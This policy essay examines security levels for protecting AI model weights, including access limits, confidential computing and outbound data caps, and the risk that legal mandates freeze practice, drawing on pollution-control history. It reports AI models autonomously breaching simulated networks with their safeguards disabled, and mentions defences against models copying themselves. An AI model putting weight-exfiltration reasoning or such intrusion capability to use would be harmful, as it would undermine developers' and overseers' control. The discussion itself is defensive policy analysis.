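In 2024, RAND thought that companies could not yet reach SL5 and would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. SL4 depended partly on hardware-protected computation, which wasn't yet ready for everyday use. Many organisations already had much of what the lower levels required.

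The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 controls would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A legislature that copied the SL4 list into law would take a side in that disagreement. RAND said its levels were not a complete standard or a compliance regime.

### Where developers stand

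Outsiders can't easily tell which security level a developer has reached. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that nobody states this publicly. The speaker also said that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. If so, the developers of those weights don't even meet SL2, which requires keeping weights off local devices.

Published policies provide only a little more information. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies on their plans to reduce risks, including the theft of weights, and the median score was 21%. It also warned that written commitments may not match what companies do.

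Work towards SL5 has begun. The first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a proposed standard for AI data centres, appeared in 2026. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5, which he and his colleagues at RAND defined. Neither document is evidence that any developer has reached it.

### Fewer people, safer hardware

Every person or machine with access to the weights gives an attacker another opportunity to steal them. Suppose an attacker has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of bribing, tricking or hacking any given employee. If 500 employees have access, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 39%, compared with about 3% if 30 have access. The real benefit of restricting access would be smaller, because an attacker who knows who the 30 are will try harder with each of them.

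RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that the weights couldn't be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Developers can avoid some of this conflict by letting researchers use the weights through software that returns results but makes the weight file hard to copy.

Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt them to run the model, and anyone who controls the machine can then read them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this with hardware protections. The chip keeps the weights encrypted everywhere except in a protected area, so an administrator who takes over the rest of the machine sees only encrypted data. To get the decryption key, the chip has to send a key server a signed description of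 the software it is running, and the server releases the key only to approved software.

The method fails if the approved software leaks the weights or an attacker breaks the chip's protection. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported the method as a next step, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024. The EU Code listed it a year later, with the qualification "as appropriate".

### How long would a theft take?

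Limits on outgoing data take advantage of the size of the weights. Suppose they fill one terabyte, or 10^12 bytes, and the only way out is a connection that carries at most 100 kilobytes, or 10^5 bytes, a second. The theft takes

10^12 ÷ 10^5 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

The delay helps only if someone notices the theft and stops it in time. Suppose the security team has a 2% chance of noticing on any given day.

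| Theft | Time needed | Chance that someone notices first |
|---|---|---|
| One terabyte through one limited connection | 116 days | 90% |
| The same weights, compressed to a quarter of their size | 29 days | 44% |
| One terabyte through 100 limited connections | 28 hours | 2% |

Thieves can compress weights by storing each number less precisely. The model becomes somewhat worse, but they may not mind.

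The last row matters because a large AI service has to send its customers a lot of data. At four or five bytes of text per token, 100 kilobytes a second is only about 20,000 tokens a second for all users together, so the company may need many connections. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about such limits. Some considered them an extremely useful defence that would barely affect legitimate use, while others thought they would do little good and a lot of harm. Both groups could be right about different systems, since a tight limit would disrupt a storage server much less than a public chatbot.

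The 116-day figure also assumes that the thief can't switch off the limit, carry the weights out on a portable drive or find another copy. RAND's SL4 therefore enforces the limit in hardware. The 2% figure is also optimistic because it treats each day as an independent chance to detect the thief, when traffic that looks normal on the first day may still look normal on the hundredth.

### Familiar controls and new ones

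Multi-factor login, encryption, software updates, access logs and background checks have a long record in ordinary computer security, and attackers often succeed because someone failed to apply them. RAND gives the example of the breach at LastPass, the password manager company. It began when attackers exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a fix had become available. A law that requires these controls would probably do some good, and inspectors can check most of them. But long use doesn't prove that a control works, and officials have reversed some older computer-security mandates.

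There is less evidence for controls designed for AI, such as filters that detect attempts to reconstruct a model from its answers and barriers that stop a model from copying itself. Confidential computing and limits on outgoing data are older, but using them to protect terabytes of weights in a busy AI service is fairly new. RAND found general uncertainty about how well many AI-specific defences worked, omitted some because evidence was limited, and expected its advice to change rapidly. A legislature that specified these defences in detail would probably have to amend the law sooner than one that required prompt software updates.

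### Thefts that nobody notices

A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, so a developer with no known thefts may have excellent defences or poor detection. Better detection could make its record look worse. RAND knew of one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked. Those leaks became public, but an intelligence service would have good reason to keep its copy secret. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

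SB 53, California's current law, won't add much evidence. Under SB 1047, developers would have had to report a theft of weights if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, according to Inside Global Tech. SB 53 counts a theft as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, according to a California State Assembly analysis (2025). A developer that found a foreign state had copied its weights might have nothing to report under that provision until the theft led to death or injury.

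Staged attacks provide better evidence and also show how long the security team takes to notice an intrusion. But RAND assumes that the most capable states have methods a hired team doesn't know.

### How quickly the attacker changes

A developer that sets a security goal must assume a level of skill in its attackers, and AI is making that skill much easier to obtain. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December, two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated network, which had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

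GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

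The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The results therefore don't show that a customer could use the public version to break into a well-defended company. They are more relevant to someone who has stolen the weights, because a thief can remove the safeguards. The lack of defenders is a bigger limitation, since a cap on outgoing data works only if someone is watching.

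In a separate test, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a smaller but still large improvement. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any in the most difficult category. Attackers may not have to steal a model to benefit from such progress. In an earlier comparison, the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models had narrowed the gap with the best models, which was 6 to 10 months in 2025. The Institute could not predict whether open-weight models would match the latest jumps.

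RAND sorted attackers by resources and abilities. If someone with a few hundred dollars can now do what used to take a skilled team, the controls RAND listed for SL2 in 2024 may no longer stop the opportunists SL2 is meant to stop. Nevo also expects AI to strengthen attackers with fewer resources. A law that required developers to keep out criminal syndicates would become stricter as the syndicates improved, but a law that copied the 2024 list for SL3 would not. The EU Code combines the two approaches by listing minimum controls and requiring a company to do more if those controls don't meet its security goal.

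### Does securing weights reduce harm?

Evidence from ordinary computer security applies fairly well to current AI systems, because weights are files stored on machines that run a lot of ordinary software. The evidence for the newer controls is weaker, and RAND's assessment predates the models that beat Zero Energy.

Attackers hired to test a defence can adapt as real ones do. But a defence that withstood them last spring needs to be tested again now, because the latest AI models may find ways in that the hired attackers missed.

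Staff may get around security controls that slow them down. For example, a researcher in a hurry might keep a spare copy of the weights on a less secure machine, where a thief could take it without having to get past the other defences. RAND's experts disagreed most about SL4 and SL5 controls that would harm productivity, collaboration and company culture.

Preventing theft is also only a proxy for preventing misuse, because people can misuse a model through its normal service, train an imitation on its answers, or download an open-weight model instead. Rivals can also steal the methods used to build a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to do this and notes that a brief conversation can convey some methods. But a thief can start using stolen weights almost immediately, whereas training a model with stolen methods still requires chips and data.

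## How a legal requirement can freeze practice

Some of the security controls RAND listed in 2024 may already be too weak against the attackers they were meant to stop. If a legislature had copied the list into law, companies could still have added newer controls, but whether they did would have depended on how much protection the newer controls added and how much the old ones cost to keep.

### A company with two methods

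Suppose an AI company faces expected harm of $100 million a year, and courts would make it pay for all of it. Method A prevents 60% of the harm and costs $10 million a year. Method B, invented later, prevents 80% and costs $25 million a year. B prevents all the harm that A does, so using both still prevents only 80%.

| Choice | Harm prevented ($ million a year) | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
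| A alone | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| B alone | 80 | 25 | 55 |
| Both | 80 | 35 | 45 |

A company that is free to choose uses B. If the law requires A, the company can't use B alone, and adding B to A would cut its net benefit from $50 million to $45 million. It stays with A, and $20 million more harm occurs each year than under B. An equivalence clause would let the company use B instead if it proved that B is equivalent to A. The company would then switch, as long as the proof costs less than the $5 million a year it gains by switching.

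The result changes if the two methods catch different harms. If B stopped 80% of the harm that A missed, running both would prevent 92% of the harm, for a net benefit of 57. The company would then run both, with or without a law.

The effect of requiring A also depends on how much of the harm the company bears. B costs $15 million more than A and prevents $20 million more harm, so a company prefers B to A only if it bears more than 75% of the harm. A company that bears less than a sixth wouldn't buy either, so requiring A would prevent $60 million of harm for $10 million without displacing B. A company whose share is between those two would choose A anyway.

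In this example, a mandate holds back only a company that already bears most of the harm it causes. An AI catastrophe could do far more damage than the developer could pay for, so the worry about freezing practice is weaker for the largest risks than for ordinary ones. But companies that bear little of the harm won't adopt B voluntarily, so the law would have to change to require it.

### When a floor acts as a ceiling

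Companies may exceed a legal minimum, but it acts as a ceiling when a company that would otherwise have done better stops there. In the example, the company must keep paying for A even if it adopts B, which makes A redundant. It stops at A because the extra harm that B would prevent is worth less than B's full cost. The same can happen if the two methods interfere with each other, if both need the same few specialists, or if the law rewards companies for meeting the minimum but not for exceeding it.

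A minimum safety requirement can lower safety even if it doesn't name a technique. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for one use. The developer and specialist share the revenue, which rises with the product's safety and performance.

Suppose, in a simplified version with only safety and a fixed split of revenue, that without regulation the developer brings the product's safety to 4 and the specialist raises it to 10. If the regulator then requires the specialist to reach 9, the developer spends nothing on safety because the specialist must reach 9 anyway. With costs that rise with the square of the effort, the developer comes out ahead, and the specialist, who now has to do all the work, stops at 9. The floor has reduced safety from 10 to 9. A second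 floor of 4 for the developer would bring it back to 10. Laufer and colleagues found that suitable floors for both companies could improve safety and benefit both of them, but this result comes from a theoretical model, not a study of real companies.

### How a market can settle on one method

Practice can also freeze without a law. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Brian Arthur (1989) modelled people choosing between two technologies, each of which improves as more people adopt it. Economists call this increasing returns.

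Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives an example with two groups of adopters. One group starts with a payoff of 10 from technology A and 8 from technology B, and the other group has the opposite preference. Each payoff rises by 1 for every ten people who have already adopted that technology. The adopters arrive in random order, and at first each picks their favourite, so each new adopter is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. Once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, even people who would have preferred B do better with A, so everybody chooses A from then on. One technology will eventually get far enough ahead, after roughly 400 adopters on average, but nobody can predict which.

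In Arthur's second version, everyone can end up with the option that pays less overall, whereas in the first version neither outcome is worse overall. Everyone gets 10 from A and 4 from B at first, but A's payoff rises by 1 for every ten people who adopt it, and B's rises by 3. The first person takes A, which makes A more attractive to the next person, so nobody ever tries B. If 100 people adopt A one after another, their payoffs add up to about 1,495, compared with about 1,885 if they had all adopted B.

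Small subsidies can't undo this, as Arthur explained in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). A subsidy of just over 6 would persuade the first adopter to choose B, but after 50 people have adopted A, it would take more than 11. A government that knows which technology it wants should therefore act early. But Arthur warned that a technology's eventual payoff can be hard to establish, and that exploring many alternatives is expensive. AI regulators have the same difficulty, because they have the most influence over practice early on, when they know least about which methods will work.

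### Do markets really lock in inferior methods?

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that it became standard largely because typing schools happened to teach touch-typing on it first. Offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave new typists a reason to learn it. In his account, this kept offices and typists from switching to the Dvorak keyboard, a better design from the 1930s.

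Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis dispute both the QWERTY example and the theory behind it. In their 1998 encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence*, they point out that August Dvorak supervised the US Navy study that favoured his keyboard, and that other studies found little or no advantage in it. In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, Kay (2013) concluded that QWERTY and its foreign variants suited their users' needs well.

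Liebowitz and Margolis's *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* objects on theoretical grounds that Arthur's second version leaves out most of what buyers and sellers do. A company that owned technology B could sell it below cost to early adopters and recover the money once B became more valuable. Buyers who expected many others to join them could also choose B from the start. Betamax video recorders went on sale about two years before VHS machines, yet VHS overtook them within months of its American launch because its tapes ran longer.

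Liebowitz and Margolis accept that old choices persist and that people sometimes regret them. They doubt that markets stay with a method when people know of a better one and switching would be worth the cost. Puffert replies that in the best-known cases, nobody could have foreseen which method would be better, so nobody could have steered the market towards it. He also notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's point about the typing schools.

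The critics have the stronger argument about QWERTY, so it is weak evidence that markets get stuck with much worse methods. Railway gauges are better evidence that early choices persist. Puffert reports that engineers have usually favoured tracks wider than the standard gauge, which the engineer George Stephenson took from horse-drawn coal wagons. Railways kept that gauge because wheels have to fit the track and trains have to run on neighbouring lines.

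### How a mandate differs from a market

This debate gives little reassurance about mandates, because a mandate blocks the ways out of lock-in that Liebowitz and Margolis describe. In the example of the two methods, a company that is free to choose will buy B at $25 million. If A is compulsory, the seller of B has to cut its price below $20 million before the same company will add it. Foresight doesn't help either, since a company that knows B is better still has to buy A. A mandate can therefore freeze practice even when neither method improves with use.

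Liebowitz and Margolis were themselves "less sanguine" about escaping lock-in where law develops from earlier law. Pierson (2000) argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* that self-reinforcing processes are likely to be common in politics. Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson's Path Dependence)* (2008) lists his reasons: political change requires many people to act together, institutions are densely connected, people with authority can use it to gain more power, and politics is complex and opaque.

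But a law can also make everyone switch at once. If all the drivers in a country keep to the left side of the road, none will switch alone, even for a small payment, but a legislature can set a date for everyone to change. It could likewise move companies off an outdated watermark faster than a market would, if legislators were willing to act.

### Six causes of lock-in and their signs

Companies that have already spent money on compliance may keep using an old method, whether or not a law requires it. A company will run old equipment for as long as that costs less than buying and running a replacement. If this were the only cause, companies would switch when the equipment wore out, and new companies would start with the better method. If new companies also adopted the old method, the cause would more likely be the rule itself or a need to be compatible with other people's equipment. Watermarks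 could create such a need, because a company that changes its watermark also needs platforms to update their detectors.

A safe harbour can make a new method legally risky. After an accident, a company that followed the approved practice can cite that in its defence, while one that tried something better has to persuade a court that it was better. *Torts and Innovation* argues that courts create a similar problem when they judge a company's care by what is customary, because this in effect taxes innovators and subsidises companies that copy conventional technology. US courts don't always defer to custom, though. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a court held that a tugboat's owner had breached its duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver, although tugs commonly had none. If a safe harbour were holding companies back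 from a new method, they would use it where the protection didn't apply, and adopt it elsewhere soon after it was added to the approved list.

Suppliers of a required method have a commercial reason to defend the rule. If they do, lobbying records and public comments would show them opposing clauses that allow equivalent methods and questioning tests of rival products. That alone would be weak evidence that the rule is freezing practice, since a supplier may be right that a rival product is worse. The evidence would be stronger if independent tests favoured the rival and suppliers still kept it out.

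Auditors could have the same effect as David's typing schools. If they learn to check only one method, companies will prefer that method because its audits are quicker and cheaper, and new auditors will learn it because companies use it. This would show up as higher audit fees, longer waits or more failed audits for companies that use an equally good alternative, even though the law allows it.

When jurisdictions copy a requirement from one another, companies find it harder to stop using the required method. If five jurisdictions require method A and a company runs one system for all of them, it can drop A only after all five have changed their laws. If each has a 50% chance of doing so within three years, independently of the others, the chance that all five will is about 3%. Researchers could look for laws that copy a requirement after the jurisdiction that created it has dropped it. The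 AI Kill Switch Act is a similar case because it takes its definition of red-teaming from a revoked executive order, but a definition doesn't oblige anyone to use a method.

But legislators don't always keep the first version of a law. Liebowitz and Margolis describe research by Bruce Kobayashi and Larry Ribstein on how US states adopted laws for limited liability companies. The laws strongly tended to become uniform, but the earliest form of a provision was not especially likely to become the standard.

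Finally, companies may hide better methods if they expect regulators to make them compulsory, a familiar worry about pollution standards based on the best available technology. Evidence of this might come from former employees or internal documents that reveal methods a company tested successfully but never mentioned to the regulator, or from improvements announced soon after a regulator has fixed its standard for several years. But a company that owns a better method may instead want the law to force its rivals to buy it. Amodei's account of using safety practices to attract recruits also suggests that some companies gain by publicising them. Hiding is therefore most likely when a method is expensive to run and rivals could copy it for free.

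### How a mandate can improve practice

In Arthur's second version, a mandate for B would have been a good policy. The early adopters would have lost out, but their experience would have improved B until it overtook A. A mandate can fund this kind of learning by guaranteeing customers for the companies that develop the method. It can also make the worst companies improve without limiting the best, as long as the law counts better practice as compliance.

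Learning from experience can also entrench the wrong method. *Backing the Wrong Horse*, a study of technology choice under increasing returns, found in simulations that stronger learning effects made the market settle on one technology sooner and made that technology more likely to be the inferior one. Its historical case is the light water nuclear reactor, which came to dominate the world market despite growing evidence that it was inferior. Learning is a reason for a mandate only if regulators choose a method with room to improve, or let companies gain experience with several.

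Kierans and colleagues argue that strict rules on documenting aircraft software have helped innovation by reducing uncertainty about liability. But those rules require companies to document and trace their work, so they are weak evidence about rules that require a particular safety technique.

### Little direct evidence from AI

AI laws are too new to provide much direct evidence of lock-in. The EU's marking duty is only months old, and neither its human oversight rules nor California's registration requirement for AI auditors has started to apply. To demonstrate lock-in, researchers would need a case in which a rule kept companies from switching to a better method they knew about.

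Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code shows how a legal requirement could freeze practice. Human approval added almost nothing to the automated check, but if a law had required a person to approve every command, Anthropic would have had to keep asking for approval. No such law applied, so the company could change its default.

The EU came closer to locking in a weak method with its December 2025 draft code on AI-generated content, which would have required forensic detection tools. The drafters made the tools optional before companies had to pay for them or auditors had to learn to check them.

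## Pollution rules based on best available technology

Pollution rules have a much longer record than AI laws. Regulators have based pollution limits on particular technologies since the early 1970s, so economists have been able to study how these limits affected invention and costs. Some of the best evidence concerns scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the exhaust of coal-fired power plants.

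### How a technology becomes a limit

To set a standard based on the best available technology (BAT), a regulator identifies the most effective pollution controls that an industry can afford. It then sets the limit at the amount of pollution a plant using those controls would still emit.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates industrial wastewater this way. EPA's *Learn about Effluent Guidelines* explains that the agency studies an industry's practices, discharges, treatment methods and finances, chooses a model technology, and derives numerical limits from its performance. Factories must meet the limits but don't have to install the model technology, so the rules are formally performance standards.

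The EPA can enforce a numerical limit on a pollutant only if there is an approved laboratory method for measuring it. Where numerical limits aren't feasible, a permit can require certain management practices instead.

Air pollution law has a similar test for new plants. The Clean Air Act, as quoted in a teaching case from MIT, requires the EPA to base its standards on the "best system of emission reduction" that has been "adequately demonstrated", taking cost into account. The demonstration requirement excludes methods that exist only in a laboratory.

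In the European Union, officials, companies and environmental groups exchange data on each industry, and the results go into a reference document. Its formal conclusions give the emission levels that plants can reach with the best available techniques. *Directive (EU) 2024/1785* (2024) explains that these levels are usually ranges, because plants of the same type differ. Permitting authorities must set limits that keep each plant's emissions within the range.

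### Why firms install the reference technology anyway

A firm that installs the reference technology can be fairly sure of meeting a limit based on it. Suppose a newer filter would save a factory $3 million over its lifetime but has a 20% chance of missing the limit, in which case the factory must spend $20 million on a replacement. The expected loss of $4 million is more than the saving, so the factory buys the reference filter. The newer filter is worth buying only if its chance of missing the limit is below 15%, which its maker may struggle to prove without customers.

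Permit procedures can add to this pressure. Under US air pollution guidance from 1987, the builder of a major new plant had to start with the most stringent control available and could move to the next most stringent only by showing that the first was technically or economically infeasible. A builder with an unusual idea therefore had more to prove than one that accepted the strictest established method.

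Some firms also have a financial reason to choose expensive equipment. Legal Planet's *Taking A Data-Driven Tour of Air Pollution Law* (2022) notes that some power companies installed scrubbers when low-sulphur coal would have been cheaper. In states that regulate electricity prices, shareholders can earn a return on large capital investments, which may explain the choice.

### The 1979 scrubber rule

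The EPA's 1971 rule for new coal plants limited sulphur dioxide to 1.2 pounds per million British thermal units (Btu) of heat in the fuel. A plant could comply by burning low-sulphur coal. In 1977 Congress told the agency to require a percentage reduction as well. The resulting 1979 rule, described in the Environmental Law Reporter's *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), required new plants to capture 90% of the sulphur, or 70% if their final emissions were below 0.6 pounds per million Btu. In practice only a scrubber could do this, so the rule effectively mandated that technique.

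Suppose one plant burns high-sulphur coal that would emit 6 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million Btu without controls, and another burns coal that would emit 1 pound. If the first plant removes 90%, it emits 0.6 pounds and complies. If the second removes 50%, it emits less than the first, 0.5 pounds, but breaks the rule because it has to remove at least 70%.

This was partly deliberate. *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (Popp, 2001) explains that the requirement was meant to protect miners' jobs in states that produced high-sulphur coal, which would have lost business if power companies had switched fuels. The best-known critique, *Clean coal/dirty air* (Ackerman and Hassler, 1981), calls the Clean Air Act a "multibillion-dollar bail-out for high-sulfur coal producers" in its subtitle. A federal appeals court nevertheless upheld the rule in 1981.

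Their critique gives a concrete example of the worry about capture. The coal producers didn't sell scrubbers, but they benefited from a rule that made scrubbers necessary. The special interests behind an AI safety mandate may likewise include groups that don't sell the required technique.

In 1990 Congress dropped the percentage requirement and set up a market in emission allowances. A plant in the scheme needed an allowance for each ton of sulphur dioxide it emitted, and it could sell any it didn't use. Plants could now install scrubbers, burn cleaner coal or buy allowances. About 55% of the reduction in emissions in 1995 came from changing fuels and 45% from scrubbers, according to an estimate that Popp cites. The scheme cost less than conventional regulation would have, though Legal Planet reports that the savings were smaller than expected.

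| | 1971 rule | 1979 rule | 1990 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants covered | New plants | New plants | 263 of the dirtiest existing units from 1995, most plants from 2000 |
| Main requirement | Emit no more than 1.2 pounds per million Btu | Also remove 90% of the sulphur, or 70% at very low emissions | Hold an allowance for every ton emitted |
| Could a plant comply with low-sulphur coal alone? | Yes | No | Yes |
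| Share of new scrubbers that removed at least 95% | 8% | 17% | 73% |

The last row comes from Popp's data. The scrubbers installed under the 1990 law were much more effective, but this alone doesn't show that the law improved the technology.

### Did the rules stop invention?

The US rules on sulphur dioxide clearly encouraged invention. *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) combined patents, research budgets, conference papers, cost records and interviews with experts. London power stations had used scrubbers since 1926, but only three commercial units were running at US power plants in 1971. Inventors filed no more than four relevant US patents a year before 1970, when Congress provided for national standards, and at least 76 a year afterwards.

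Government research funding had much less effect than regulation. In the longest series of patents, changes in public research spending explained only 4% of the variation, while new laws and one serious attempt to pass a law explained 39%. In a narrower set of patents from 1975 onwards, government action explained 64%. These percentages may exaggerate the effect of regulation, because the researchers chose the periods when they expected inventors to respond, but the jump in patents around 1970 is hard to explain without regulation.

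Taylor and colleagues also found that scrubbers improved through use. Early ones corroded and clogged, and workers sometimes had to clear them with jackhammers or dynamite. Power companies then trained specialist operators. Records from 88 plants showed that operating costs fell by 17% each time the total electricity generated with scrubbers doubled. The capital cost of a standard scrubber halved over about 20 years, with most of the fall before 1990.

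But the 1979 rule also discouraged research into a different approach, removing sulphur from coal before burning it. The commercial versions removed less than 30% of the sulphur, too little for a new plant under the rule. Patenting dropped sharply and didn't recover after 1990. The loss may have been small if the method had little potential, but a rule that gave credit for partly cleaned coal would have tested that better.

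The 1990 law also closed off research. Inventors had expected Congress to require cheap scrubbers with moderate removal rates at older plants. Instead, the law left the choice to power companies, which found it cheapest to burn low-sulphur coal at many plants and fit highly effective scrubbers at a few. This ended hopes of a large market for the cheaper design. A flexible rule can therefore steer inventors away from a technology, though plants were still allowed to use the cheaper design.

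#### Cheaper scrubbers or cleaner air?

In a working paper that became a journal article in 2003, Popp examined what kind of invention each policy produced. He used survey data on 180 scrubbers installed between 1972 and 1997. For each year, he estimated inventors' accumulated knowledge by counting patents, giving less weight to old ones and to those too new for their ideas to have spread. He then tested whether more knowledge was associated with better pollution removal or lower operating costs, after accounting for coal prices, regulation and other differences between plants.

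Patents from before 1990 made scrubbers cheaper to run but hardly any better at removing sulphur. Four years after it was granted, an average patent from this period saved a plant about $4,100 a year, compared with typical operating costs of $3.05 million. At roughly 71 patents a year, one year's patents would cut operating costs by nearly 10% but raise the removal rate by only about 0.02 percentage points. One year's patents from the 1990s raised the removal rate by 1.58 points and also cut costs.

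Incentives can explain the difference. A plant that had to remove 90% of its sulphur gained nothing by removing 95%, and 44% of the scrubbers installed under the 1979 rule removed exactly 90%. Once plants could trade allowances, those that removed more had more to sell.

Taylor and colleagues are more sceptical about trading. They point out that the best scrubbers could already remove 95% of the sulphur in 1989, before the new law. They also cite the legal scholar David Driesen, who argues that trading may weaken the overall incentive to innovate because it rewards some firms for doing more while letting others do less. The 1989 figure doesn't necessarily contradict Popp's results, since he measured the scrubbers that plants bought. The industry may have known how to build a 95% scrubber for years before many plants had a reason to buy one.

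#### Why the cost studies disagree

Bellas (1998), in *Empirical evidence of advances in scrubber technology*, found no significant progress, since newer designs weren't significantly cheaper after he allowed for their characteristics. He used data on US scrubbers installed up to 1992 and estimated each one's lifetime cost as purchase price plus 15 years of operating costs. Individual scrubbers did get cheaper to run as they aged, which fits the evidence that operators learned from experience.

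*Technological Change for Sulfur Dioxide Scrubbers under Market-Based Regulation* (Lange and Bellas, 2005) extended the analysis with data from 1985 to 2002. It used a hedonic model, which estimates how much each feature of a product adds to its cost, to compare scrubbers of different sizes and designs. Scrubbers installed under the 1990 law were cheaper to buy and run than older ones. But costs dropped only once, whereas they should have kept falling if the allowance market had kept rewarding better technology.

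Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Taylor and colleagues compared cost estimates over time for the same hypothetical 500-megawatt plant, while Bellas used the costs of real scrubbers at very different plants. Bellas also modeled technological progress as a steady trend, which Popp argues can miss bursts of invention.

Scrubber prices are also an imperfect guide to technology because scrubber makers had few competitors. Perino (2010), in *Price Discrimination Based on Downstream Regulation*, counted fewer than six active suppliers in an average year. He found that they charged higher mark-ups to plants in the allowance scheme than to similar plants under emission limits. Better technology could have reduced suppliers' costs more than it reduced the prices plants paid.

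A later study, *Policy Innovation Impacts on Scrubber Electricity Usage* (Lange and Bellas, 2006), examined how much electricity scrubbers used between 1996 and 2003. Allowance trading made no measurable difference, but scrubbers in states that had opened their electricity markets to competition used 30% to 45% less, probably because the plants could profit from any electricity they saved.

The studies show that scrubbers kept improving under the 1979 mandate, as inventors made them cheaper and operators learned to run them better. But the mandate stopped new plants from choosing a different way to cut pollution, and it gave them little reason to go beyond 90%.

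### When only new plants must comply

The 1971 and 1979 rules applied to new plants because fitting equipment to old ones costs more. This gave power companies a reason to keep old plants running, and they built fewer new plants than the EPA had expected. Perino studied 247 older boilers that joined the allowance scheme in 1995. None had a scrubber before the 1990 law, but 22 had one by 1999.

A stricter rule for new plants can increase pollution. Suppose an old plant emits 50,000 tons of sulphur dioxide a year. A new one would emit 15,000 tons with low-sulphur coal, or 5,000 with the scrubber the rule requires. Without the rule, the owner replaces the old plant now, and emissions over the next 30 years total 450,000 tons. If the cost of the scrubber makes the owner wait ten years, emissions total 600,000 tons. In this example, the rule increases pollution if it delays replacement by more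 than six years and eight months.

Congress tried to deal with this in 1977 by requiring modern controls when a company modified an old plant in a way that increased pollution. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Clean Air and the Politics of Coal*, the requirement, read literally, would have covered almost any change, so the EPA later exempted routine maintenance, repair and replacement. Companies and regulators then argued over what counted as routine.

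State rules complicate the comparison between mandates and trading. Frey (2008) found that plants in the allowance scheme were likely to install a scrubber if they faced strict state regulations and expected low installation costs. Some plants may therefore have bought scrubbers in the trading era as much because of older-style regulation as because of the market.

### Building codes, chlorine plants and cars

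Evidence from other industries suggests that mandates sometimes have very little effect. In a 1995 study, the economists Adam Jaffe and Robert Stavins compared the insulation in new homes across US states. Builders used more insulation where it was cheaper or where energy cost more, but building codes made no detectable difference. A code changes little if most builders already meet it, so this is evidence more about weak requirements than strict ones.

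Lori Snyder, Nolan Miller and Stavins studied US chlorine makers in 2003. A cleaner membrane process was replacing older ones that relied on mercury or asbestos. Regulation increased the cleaner process's share of the industry by encouraging plants with the older processes to close, but it didn't significantly encourage existing plants to switch. A regulator who saw only the rising share could have wrongly concluded that firms were upgrading.

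The usual example of successful technology forcing is the US car industry. In 1970 Congress ordered cuts of about 90% in car emissions by the middle of the decade, although no car in production could meet that target. The companies resisted, and regulators and Congress postponed the deadlines several times. But most new American cars had catalytic converters by the 1975 model year, and manufacturers broadly met the targets for carbon monoxide and unburned fuel in the early 1980s. Congress relaxed the target for nitrogen oxides. The law set a limit and a date but did not require converters, and engineers could test a car's exhaust to see whether a new design worked.

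Hounshell and his co-authors found a similar pattern in power plants. They used patents to study nitrogen oxide controls in Japan, Germany and the United States, and found that innovation came only after governments had adopted strict rules. These cases support strict limits more than requirements to use a particular technique. They also show that legislators who try to force new technology should expect some missed deadlines.

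### How the EU updates its standards

A BAT standard goes out of date unless someone revises it. US law requires EPA to review its wastewater limits every year and revise them if appropriate, but a review doesn't have to lead to a new limit. In the EU, experts periodically revise the reference documents.

The 2024 revision of the Industrial Emissions Directive tries to speed up these reviews. Pollution Solutions reported that the exchange of information for each reference document can now take no more than four years. An advisory forum must then give its opinion within six months of the experts' final meeting. Existing plants generally get another four years to comply after the conclusions are published, so more than eight years can pass between the start of a review and the last plant's improvements. That delay is tolerable for a power station, which may run for decades, but an AI model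 could be several generations out of date by then.

The revision also covers emerging techniques in more detail. These are promising methods that firms don't yet use widely. Where the data are good enough, the conclusions should include performance levels, such as for energy, water and material use, that are binding for established techniques and indicative for emerging ones. Indicative levels let firms see where the standard may be heading without forcing them to buy something that may not work. A new innovation centre, INCITE, will look for emerging techniques and evaluate them.

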